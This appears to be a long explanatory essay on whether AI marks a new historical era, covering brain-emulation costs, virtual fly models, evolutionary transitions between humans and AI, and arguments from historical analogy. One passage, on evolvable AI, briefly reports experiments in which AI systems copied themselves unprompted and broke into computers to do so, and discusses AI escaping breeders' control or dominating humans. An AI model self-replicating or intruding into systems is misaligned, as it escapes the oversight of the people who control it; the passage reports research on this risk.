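Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. A short summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, at which a human connectome would cost $86 billion. That figure may be too low, because a human brain contains some 15 to 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's, and all of it needs imaging.

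Cheap maps of the brain's wiring would not be enough. According to the summary, the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated its 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses. One of the better models of the worm's neural activity can predict it for about 20 seconds.

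This is direct evidence about Hanson's second step. Uploading may not need a theory of the mind, but neuroscientists do not yet know the "language" of a worm's brain well enough to translate it.

The Allen Institute, where one of the survey's authors works, quotes researchers who nevertheless expect full emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly between 2029 and 2034. They think a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

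### The fruit flies of 2026

Early in 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Futurism, the company hopes to emulate a mouse brain next and eventually a human one.

The brain in the video comes mainly from a model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each of its roughly 127,400 neurons adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses in the connectome determines the strength of each connection, and the researchers adjusted only one parameter to make the model work.

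They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and every time this fired a neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, that neuron fired in only one simulation out of a hundred, so the real wiring clearly mattered.

Shiu and colleagues also compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The paper's claim of more than 90 per cent accuracy is based on these results. Answering "no" for every type would have scored 87 per cent, so the more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that triggered the movement. Still, the test covered only one movement. The model also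 missed a type of neuron that strongly affects feeding, probably because it works through signalling chemicals that the model leaves out.

To produce the video, Eon connected this model to a virtual fly body that other researchers had built. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds events such as a taste of sugar into the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands to a fly's body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The brain's visual activity is prominent in the video but has little influence on what the fly does.

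Eon acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The lack of learning matters most for Hanson's argument, because an upload that couldn't learn could hardly hold a job.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that nearly the same video could have come from a short script: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. A team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton made a similar point by experiment. They connected a model of the worm's brain to a virtual fly body and used machine learning to train the combination to walk, as described in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so lifelike walking does not show that a fly's brain is in control.

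Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was not a full copy. His shuffling test is good evidence that the real wiring matters for feeding, but Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the wiring mattered for the fly in the video.

A newer connectome of a male fly includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Its release prompted another round of videos, including one of a fly playing the video game *Beat Saber*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The game-playing fly had trained on one song and could not play others. The new map should make better simulations possible, but it does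 not record how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds to a signal.

### Stanford's model of the human brain

In November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Participants will watch, listen, remember and describe things while one scanner locates brain activity to about a millimetre and another times it to about a millisecond. The team will then train an AI model to predict this activity.

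The Stanford Digital Brain Project differs from uploading. Its scans cannot show what each neuron does, because a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of them. On the project's page (2026), Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal finer detail than either scan contains. The project has to test this hypothesis. Even if it holds, the model will draw on many people, and nothing in the plan would recover one person's memories.

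Other "digital twins" are coarser still. *Nearly 7,000 "Digital Twin Brains" Successfully Built* (Zhang, 2026) describes models fitted to scans of 6,986 people to study ageing and disease. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, with an average of nearly a billion neurons per region.

### What AI agents already have

AI agents share several of the properties that make uploads economically important.

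| Property | An upload, if it worked | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies start with all the original's skills | Yes | Yes |
| Can run faster than a person | Yes, on more hardware | Yes, on many tasks |
| Can pause, or return to a saved state | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps learning on the job | Yes, as a brain does | Partly, mostly through notes and retraining |
| Has the whole range of a skilled person's abilities | Yes | No, abilities are uneven |
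| Has motives that people know from long experience | Yes, at first | No |
| Remembers a particular person's life | Yes | No |

Most of Hanson's argument about wages depends on the first three rows, so much of it applies to AI without any brain scanning. His lawyer earns a wage, repays her loan and decides whether to copy herself, whereas an AI agent's owner decides how many copies to run and keeps whatever the copies earn. Falling wages would therefore shift income towards owners even faster with AI than with uploads.

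AI agents also have the advantage that a developer can train one new model on what thousands of copies have done. Uploads could not pool their experience like this unless scientists learned to merge brains, which Hanson expected to happen only after the upload era had ended.

Uploads would probably also cost more to run. Hanson assumed in 1994 that an upload would need 10^15 operations a second, the same figure that Erdil and Besiroglu later used to price an AI worker. In the web edition of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale simulation at about 10^19, ten thousand times more. That much computing would cost about $150 million at the 2023 price Erdil and Besiroglu used, and the cost would take about 33 years to fall to $15,000 at the rate of decline they assumed. The estimate is rough, since the two editions of the survey differ at least fiftyfold on the computing needed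 for a mouse. But an upload would still probably need more computing than an AI, because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, while AI developers can use any method that works.

For these reasons, AI will probably replace human workers before uploads could, if either does. AIs doing research might then solve the scientific problems that hold uploading back, in which case uploading would be a result of the new era rather than its cause.

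Mind uploading could still change society in ways that AI agents do not. An upload could claim to be a citizen, with the original's property, marriage and right to vote, and so could each of its copies. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies a court should punish for a crime that one of them committed. If an upload could make a million copies of itself before an election, a country would have to give up either equal votes or the rule that every adult citizen can vote.

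## The comparison with major transitions in evolution

An upload that could vote, own property and copy itself would be a new kind of person in law. Evolutionary biologists, by contrast, use "new individual" to mean a whole, such as an animal made of cells, that natural selection can act on as one unit. A few of them think AI could help to produce one. They compare this possible change with a handful of others in nearly four billion years of life, rather than with the rise of civilisation.

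### Eight changes and two criteria

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described these changes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their list has eight entries.

| Before | After | New individual? | New way of passing on information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that copy themselves | Groups of such molecules inside a membrane | Yes | No |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes | Yes | Partly, since joined genes travel together |
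| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | No | Yes |
| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus | Yes | No |
| Organisms that clone themselves | Populations that reproduce sexually | Disputed | Yes, since offspring mix two parents' genes |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Partly, since dividing cells also pass on their type |
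| Solitary animals | Colonies with members that do not breed, such as ants | Yes | No |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Disputed | Yes |

The last two columns are simplified, and biologists dispute several of the entries, but the columns show that the list mixes two kinds of change, a new level of individual and a new system of inheritance. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two often, but not always, arrive together. Szathmáry co-wrote the paper.

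A new individual appears when things that used to reproduce by themselves can reproduce only as parts of something larger. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now multiply only inside cells. Language is on the list under the other criterion, because it let people pass on what they had learned without waiting for genes to change. It would belong there even if no human group had ever become anything like an organism. AI could also meet only one of the two criteria.

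According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that the past major transitions could easily not have happened and that there may never be another.

### Reeds, wells and glowing bacteria

Natural selection can act on anything that varies, reproduces and resembles its parents, including honeybee colonies. Some colonies do better than others, successful colonies produce new ones, and a daughter colony resembles its parent because its members descend from a single queen. It is hard to explain how groups first came to reproduce. Group reproduction is so complex that one would expect selection among groups to have produced it, but that selection cannot begin until groups reproduce.

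Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist who works on bacteria, offers a way out of this circle in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He proposes that the surroundings can supply what the groups lack, and calls this ecological scaffolding.

His first example is a pond with scattered reeds. The bacteria in it need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, where they can stay only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new mat on the empty reed. The new mat resembles its parent mat because it grows from a single cell of it. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, though the cells haven't evolved any ability to do this as a group. A cell that multiplies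 fast but makes a short-lived mat will lose in the long run to a slower cell whose mat lasts.

Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One glows red and the other green, and an even mixture looks yellow. The experiment worked like this:

1. They put equal numbers of red and green cells into each of 60 small wells.
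2. After 48 hours they measured the colour of every well, kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and discarded the rest.
3. From each of the 30 they took two samples of about 100 cells and put each sample into a fresh well, which made 60 communities again.
4. They repeated this for 35 rounds, or 70 days.

In a control, the researchers chose the 30 survivors at random. Green cells grow slightly faster than red ones, and by the end every control community was entirely green. When they chose by colour, the communities stayed yellow. Selection among communities had overcome the advantage that green cells had within each one.

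Chance also weakened inheritance. A random sample of 100 cells from a well with equal numbers of red and green cells will contain between 40 and 60 red cells about 96 per cent of the time, so daughter communities often differ noticeably from their parent even before the green cells start to outgrow the red.

The experiment shows that outsiders can make a group evolve as a unit, but not that the group can learn to manage without them. Plastic walls kept the communities separate, and the researchers made new communities from old ones. Rainey expects that with more time the cells would evolve ways to keep the balance themselves. Suppose that one daughter community in ten closely resembles its parent, and then a mutant red cell appears that interacts with green cells so that half the daughters do. The mutant's descendants would soon fill the plate. In mathematical models, communities that evolve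 such interactions keep producing daughters like themselves after the scaffold is removed, but the bacteria in the experiment had not reached that point.

### A phone handed down to a child

Rainey then asks whether a scaffold could do the same to people, starting with groups of humans. A ruthless government could assign everyone to a group, forbid people to move between groups or have children outside their own, and split the successful groups in two while breaking up the others. Such groups would evolve, but only while somebody enforced the rules, because members would gain by breaking them. To become a lasting individual, a group would need something like a queen who had all the children. Rainey considers this infinitely unlikely and says it would be horrific.

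Rainey thinks a partnership between a person and an AI device would be much easier. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Devices do not reproduce, but their contents can be copied. So he imagines a law that makes everybody carry an AI device and makes parents copy what is on theirs to the devices they give their children. Pairs of person and device would then vary, leave offspring pairs and pass on their features. If one family's device gave better medical advice and more of the family's children survived, the family's descendants and its software would both become more common. Rainey expects that over many generations people and devices would come to depend on each other so much that the law would no longer be necessary.

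Some of this already happens when parents give children their old phones with the apps still installed. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, which most animals get only from their mothers. He argues that mitochondria from both parents would compete inside the child and let harmful mutations spread. He also worries about who would write the software, because a government or a religious movement could use the devices to steer behaviour, and children would inherit the bias.

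People depended on tools long before they had phones, so one could make the same argument about hammers. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and prompt the user to act at the same time.

The greater difficulty is that families' devices may not differ enough. Most AI assistants run on a few models, and when a company updates its model, every family using it gets the same change at once. A child might inherit stored conversations and settings, but the underlying model would come from the company. In the experiment, this would be like pouring the same fresh mixture into all 60 wells after every round.

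Success in evolution also means having more descendants, which is not what people usually want from AI. An assistant that made its owner rich might even lead the owner to have fewer children, as rising incomes have done since the nineteenth century. Selection would favour assistants whose owners had large families, even if those assistants gave poor advice in other ways.

### Three routes to a combined individual

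Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg put the idea to a wider audience in 2025, in an opinion piece for the journal *PNAS*. Its opening paragraphs, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe a different arrangement, in which an AI system spread across the world never reproduces but persists, learns from people and shapes what they do. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg see: AI systems already influence whom people marry and which jobs they get, people train the systems that then affect their behaviour, and some people are starting to rely on AI for memory and decisions. In the combined individual, humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

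Those signs are evidence of influence and dependence. People depend just as heavily on electricity, and nobody thinks a person and a power station form an organism. Rainey comes close to conceding this in the next paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), where he separates three routes and asks of each whether the combination of human and AI would itself have offspring.

| Route | What the AI does | Does the combination reproduce? |
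|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting infrastructure | Persists and improves through retraining | No |
| 2. AI lineages | Copies itself, varies and evolves, then forms partnerships with people | It could, if the partners' interests became aligned |
| 3. Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children under a stable rule | Yes |

He places today's large language models in the first route, which also covers the arrangement in the 2025 article. These models can change which people do well, but they remain largely outside what he counts as an individual because person and model do not reproduce as a whole. His clearest candidate for a new individual is the third route, in which a device is handed to a child.

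"Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within. People made AI themselves, whereas most earlier transitions joined separate organisms together. Rainey's best evidence that a lineage can produce something that evolves independently comes from contagious cancers. A tumour that spreads among dogs began as the cells of one dog and has outlived that animal by many generations. But the tumour harms the dogs that carry it, and it never became part of how dogs reproduce. It supports the claim that a new lineage can start from within an existing one, but does not show that the new lineage then rejoins the old one as a partner.

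If such a partnership did form, people might not be in charge of it. The complex cell arose when one microbe took in another. The host's line gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other microbe became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, and points out that in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the resulting forms of life were more complex and stable. That is true, but it was the whole that became stable, which offers little reassurance to people who expect to be parts.

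### AI that evolves without people

The second route needs AI that evolves by itself. In April 2026 Szathmáry, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, warned that this could happen soon. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open and no one controls it. Szathmáry had once allowed that there might be no more major transitions, but he told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that if people failed to act, a new one might lead to AI replacing humans or at least dominating them.

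The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this exaggerates how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he observes that developers do improve AI through cycles of variation and selection, but that they set the tests and control the copying at every stage. He compares this with the domestication of cattle, which farmers have bred for thousands of years into animals that suit farmers' needs.

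In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare and disastrous fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers to copy themselves. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat.

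Boudry's description fits the leading models better, because companies decide which to train, keep and sell. One escaped copy would not change that. Evolution would require many copies, with inherited differences that made some spread more than others. But those conditions do not depend on human births, so if they were ever met, AI could go through many generations in a year. This would first produce a population of AI systems. Those systems and people could form a combined individual only if their reproduction also became tied together.

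### Whether human societies are already individuals

Some biologists suspect that a transition began long before AI, with human societies as the new individuals. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) tested this against three criteria: size, specialisation, and inseparability, meaning that the parts can no longer survive and reproduce outside the whole. He and a colleague had earlier tried these criteria on multicellular organisms and insect colonies. He followed the largest polity of each period over the last 12,000 years and measured specialisation by the number of occupations.

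| Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribes | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, about 3800 to 3100 BCE | About 90,000 with the surrounding country | More than 10 |
| Egypt, about 2500 to 1900 BCE | 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | More than a billion in the largest state | 5,412 on an American official list |

Carmel dates inseparability to the first cities. A few members of a foraging band could leave and start again because most adults knew how to do most things, but a potter and a temple clerk from Uruk could not have founded a self-sufficient society.

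He hypothesises that human society is undergoing a transition driven by culture and technology. He thinks it is in an "embryonic phase", because states still form and collapse easily. He also suggests ways to test the hypothesis. If he is right, societies should over time exert more control over their members, meet more of their basic needs and win a larger share of disputes with individuals, and their populations should depend less on climate.

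The trends in size and specialisation are hard to dispute. But Carmel recorded only the high points and left out the collapses, which makes growth look steadier than it was. He also had no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past, so he had to assume inseparability, though the assumption is reasonable. A more serious problem is that all three criteria measure how complex and interdependent a society is, and a complex, interdependent society need not have offspring. Rainey rejects the whole idea for this reason. He says one society may replace another, much as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it does not produce daughter societies as a beehive does. Even the competition between states that Turchin describes need not make them individuals that reproduce.

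Carmel himself notes an important difference. In organisms and insect colonies, the first specialisation is reproductive. Some cells or insects breed while the others work, even in groups of only hundreds. Human societies have thousands of occupations and billions of members, yet none has a breeding caste. Carmel replies that a cultural transition would not need one, because culture spreads between unrelated people. He may be right, but without a breeding caste, a person's fate would not be tied to their society's as a worker ant's is to its colony's, since a person can emigrate and raise children elsewhere.

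Carmel and colleagues' collection of papers on the subject ends with a piece by the biologist Daniel McShea, who thinks no such transition has happened, is happening or is likely to happen soon.

### One unit of selection without one mind

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that even if Rainey's pairs of people and devices became evolutionary individuals, each pair would not necessarily be a single mind. Many biological groups evolve as a unit without thinking as one.

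Shi counts something as a cognitive individual if its parts jointly keep and revise a shared picture of events, which they can use for many purposes over a long time. He sets out five levels at which a person and an AI system might be joined:

- At the first level the AI is a tool, and the user could give it up without changing any habits of thought.
- At the second it organises information for a person who still sets the goals and judges the results. Shi considers this common today.
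- At the third the two develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other.
- At the fourth they share records, so that what happens next depends on their history together.
- At the fifth they remember and reason as one system. Nobody has shown that this exists.

A driver who gets lost without a navigation app depends on it completely, but the app is still outside her mind in Shi's sense. A memory that she and an AI could each change would be stronger evidence. For example, her recollection of a holiday would correct the AI's record, and what the AI retrieved would change how she later remembered the holiday and planned the next one.

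Shi admits that making shared representations the test is a theoretical choice, and philosophers who define the mind by bodily action would choose differently. The distinction is still useful, because a person could also reach the fifth level without an evolutionary transition. A woman who had shared her memories with one AI system for fifty years might reach that level and die childless, having contributed nothing to any such transition. Her case probably matters more than Rainey's to most people who wonder whether AI will change what a person is.

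### Culture as a second kind of inheritance

Wolpert and Harper (2025), in *The Computational Power of a Human Society*, emphasise information. Much like Turchin, they treat the growth of human societies since the end of the last ice age as one transition that is still going on. Its new medium is culture, which stores what people have learned about the world, alongside the information in their DNA. They describe a society as a computer that takes in information and energy, acts on its environment, and keeps the instructions that allow it to continue. Language made this possible, and writing and digital computers later amplified it.

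By the same reasoning, AI would be a further stage of a change that is already about ten thousand years old. This view fits the long record of growth in societies better than the view that the change begins in the 2020s. But a transition that includes farming, the first states, printing and the computer is broad enough to include almost any important invention, so we learn little about how much difference AI will make by calling it part of that transition.

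Wolpert and Harper, like Carmel, measure the change by the variety of occupations, because they treat each occupation as a set of instructions for doing something. If AI took over most jobs, the number of human occupations might fall while the stock of working instructions grew. Anyone using the measure would then have to count what the machines do as well.

There is a good case that AI already passes on information in a new way. Every copy of a model starts with the original's skills, and retraining can carry improvements into later versions. Rainey compares this with the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed two centuries ago and biologists rejected as the main explanation of evolution. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the strength he gains at the forge.

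AI models get much of their knowledge from human writing, and people at a few companies decide what the next version will learn. AI therefore looks more like a new channel within human culture than a separate system of inheritance. Even so, language used to need one person to produce it and another to understand it, whereas one AI system can now train another on its output without anyone reading that output.

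### Thirty-five rounds with people

A new individual would take much longer if it depended on parents and children. Rainey calls transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", which is fair for the first step, since a parliament could pass his law within a year. But the bacteria needed 70 days for 35 rounds of selection, and they still relied on the researchers at the end. With human generations of about 28 years, 35 rounds would take 980 years. If a country adopted the law in 2027, most of the first children to inherit a device at birth would pass it on in the 2050s, when the original software would be long out of date.

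Businesses might make such a transition sooner. Firms compete, but they seldom reproduce, because it is expensive to train new staff and rebuild an organisation somewhere else. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in AI systems, the firm could copy them to a new site, hire people there and produce a daughter company much like itself. A firm that did this once a year would complete 35 rounds of copying in 35 years. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short student paper with preliminary results, argues that competition among such firms could start a transition that nobody intended.

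Franchises have copied their routines from one restaurant to the next for decades, but the restaurants do not reproduce, because head office usually decides where to open new ones. A firm run largely by AI agents might make that decision itself. Its human employees could still resign and would have children outside the firm, so their reproduction would not depend on the firm's in the way that a mitochondrion's depends on its cell's. The evolving unit would be the software and the organisation around it, with people as replaceable staff.

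## How arguments from historical analogy go wrong

Rainey's warning that people could end up like mitochondria compares AI with something that happened about two billion years ago. Most arguments about whether AI will begin a new era also depend on a comparison with the past. Written out in full, such an argument has four parts:

- a past case, such as the printing press
- a present case, such as AI chatbots
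- a property they share, such as making text much cheaper to produce
- a conclusion that rests on the property, for instance that AI will weaken today's experts as printing weakened the Catholic Church

An argument from historical analogy fails if the property the two cases share did not produce the past effect, or produced it only under conditions that are missing now. People seldom check this, because they usually say "AI is the new printing press" without naming the shared property or its effect.

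The choice of which property to compare can affect policy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI with nuclear technology because its risks are irreversible and global, with the Industrial Revolution because it affects productivity and work, and with fifty years of computing because it continues that history. All three comparisons could be correct, but a government that heard only the first might want something like arms control, while one that heard only the last might see no need for new laws.

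People also pick analogies for their effect on an audience. Finn (2025), in *False Parallels*, notes that some people use them to call for regulation, but that they frequently make AI seem normal, as when someone calls ChatGPT just the new calculator. Leaders of AI companies have used them to make the disruption look smaller and the change look inevitable. Finn finds many of these parallels misleading, but wants historians to offer better ones instead of dismissing the use of analogies.

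### AI as the new printing press

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose making such comparisons precise by identifying three things about each technology: the human activity it changes (its "site"), the principle by which it organises what it works on (its "governing logic"), and the mechanism that performs the work. The site matters because one invention can have different effects on different activities. The telegraph gave newspapers short factual dispatches and made modern speculation possible in commodity markets.

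They then distinguish between *structural* consequences, which follow from the mechanism, and *contingent* ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Their main examples are the index and the encyclopaedia, but the same steps work for the printing press.

| | Printing press | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Copying texts that somebody has written | Finding and summarising information |
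| Governing logic | A text is a fixed thing to multiply | An answer is something to infer from patterns in many texts |
| Mechanism | Inked type on paper | Predicting the next fragment of text |
| Structural consequence | Thousands of identical copies | Answers that blend their sources, so readers can't easily trace a claim |
| Contingent consequence | The split in the Western Church | Whether developers publish their training data |

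Printing let scholars in different cities discuss the same diagram on the same page, but a language model can give two people different answers to the same question. Anyone who thinks printing helped science by giving everyone the same text therefore has no reason to expect that benefit from AI.

The analogy between printing and AI holds in that both make text cheap. In the 1470s a Venetian monk and scribe, Filippo de Strata, complained that printers were flooding the market with indecent books at prices anyone could afford. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* likens his complaint to current worries about AI-generated "slop".

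But according to Qadri and colleagues, cheap printed text split the Church only with the help of movements to translate religious texts into everyday languages and local princes who protected the reformers. In Health Data Management's *A tech observer says we're thinking about AI in the wrong way*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci points out that Church leaders at first welcomed the press because it let them print the indulgences they were selling (documents that promised relief from punishment for sins). Cheap printing therefore helped both sides. Someone who expects AI to topple today's experts would have to say who will protect the challengers, as the princes protected the reformers.

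AI makes many kinds of text easy to produce, so institutions that relied on text being laborious to write, such as courses that grade essays, will have to change. The comparison supports this modest claim but does not suggest a new era.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the line between structural and contingent is less firm than the table makes it look. They overstate the case when they say that printing permanently eliminated the errors of hand-copying. In 1631 the King's printers in London left "not" out of the commandment against adultery and reproduced the mistake in a whole edition of the Bible. Printers also corrected pages partway through a run and sold both versions, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio differ from one another. Their description of a model's answer as a kind of statistical consensus of its training text has a similar weakness, because it fits the proof of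 the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture no better than "information retrieval" does.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what AI resembles

To predict what AI will do from several past cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to compare AI with. Hanson uses the series of great accelerations in growth. He defended this choice against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. For a hand-coded system, Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

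Whether a forecaster expects transformative AI to produce one winner or many depends largely on which past transitions they treat as precedents. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly, mainly because by then people could copy one another's methods. A forecaster who uses the origin of life as the precedent will therefore expect one winner, while one who uses farming and industry will expect many.

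Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was using a category in place of an argument. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, his reply to Hanson, he wrote that Hanson applied the word "singularity" to everything from the first human brains to future AI, and that choosing such a broad word was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". The only event Yudkowsky would compare with self-improving AI was the start of life, and then only in size. They also valued farming for different reasons, Hanson because the economy grew faster and Yudkowsky, as he explained in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, because settled farming led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing.

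Yudkowsky's rule was to extend a pattern only as long as its causes stay the same. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. It held while human engineers designed the chips, so he saw no reason to expect the same pace from designers that thought a million times faster.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply, and Yudkowsky's own dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* shows why. One character says that after watching many people sleep, you can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but you should be less confident about a cat. Another asks what will stop managers of software projects, which usually run late, from insisting that their own project is as different from the others as a cat is from a human. The first replies that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. That may be true, but managers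 who wrongly believe their project is an exception feel just as certain as those who are right.

Hanson answered that similarity depends on the purpose. A hammer may resemble a mask in colour and texture, which matters if you are choosing something to hang on a wall but doesn't help you judge how hard the hammer is to carry. By this standard, his own class of three or four accelerations is a good one for predicting how fast an economy might grow. It is less clearly suited to predicting whether a single AI project could take over, because it contains little evidence about single projects.

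Legal scholars have argued over a similar problem, since judges decide cases by comparing them to earlier ones. According to *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, the similarities people notice depend on their knowledge and training. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky fits this account well. Hanson relied on economists' research on growth, Yudkowsky relied on his own theory of how minds and evolution search for solutions, and each found the other's comparison strange.

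It is still unclear whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right, because they argued about an AI that improves itself without people, and none yet exists. They discussed two ways of building machine intelligence, coding it by hand and emulating brains, but developers made today's leading systems by training them on enormous amounts of data instead. Several companies now have systems of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

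### Eras and stories made afterwards

Historians decide when an era began after they know how it turned out. "Industrial Revolution" became a common term in English only in the 1880s, more than a century after the change began, following lectures by the historian Arnold Toynbee. A list of past eras contains only changes that turned out to be enormous, so it can't show how often changes that look enormous at the time turn out that way.

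A list of past transitions also leaves open how to measure the gaps between them. By Hanson's fitted dates, industry took over nearly seven thousand years after farming did. Someone who counts in years would expect to wait thousands of years for the next such change. Hanson instead counts doublings of the economy. The farming era contained fewer than eight, and a century at his industrial pace contains about sixteen, so he considers the next change roughly due. Counting doublings makes some sense because growth is a more plausible cause of a new era than the passing of time. But two transitions cannot confirm that it is the right measure, and Garfinkel found the growth figures doubtful.

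Adding older cases does not help much. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson extends the series to five eras by adding the growth of the universe and then of animal brains, but he warns that these earlier entries are very speculative.

In hindsight, people can also turn a messy episode into a lesson. *Photography as historical analogy* (nothing new under the sun, 2026) describes how people retell the arrival of photography as a fable in which artists fear a machine and those who overcome their fear do well. In 1839 the painter Paul Delaroche praised the invention as a great service to artists, but a popular story has him seeing an early photograph and declaring painting dead, a remark that first appears in print decades later.

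### Ages that people announced too soon

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission's forecasters expected around a thousand large reactors in the United States by 2000, but the country had just over a hundred that year. Nuclear weapons transformed war between great powers, but reactors now supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and hardly anyone says we live in the atomic age.

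Smaller promises fail in the same way. The inventor of the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, said in 2001 that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. Inside Story contrasts the Segway with the iPhone, which doubters also dismissed and which led to services such as Uber and mobile access to social media. Anyone could have compared the Segway to the car in 2001, and the comparison became ridiculous only when people did not buy the scooter.

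AI has its own history of overstated predictions, which the post *70 years of AI hype* (2025) describes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He expected it to design still better machines, so that people would never need to invent anything else.

These failures are relevant because they belong in the reference class of technologies hailed as the start of a new age. If three out of twenty such technologies had lived up to the claim, the next one would have about a 15 per cent chance of doing so, before considering any other evidence. Nobody has compiled such a list, so the true figure is unknown. But a forecast can be wrong about when a technology will arrive and still be right that it will. Good's forecast shows that experts judge timing badly, but it provides very little evidence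 about whether such a machine is possible.

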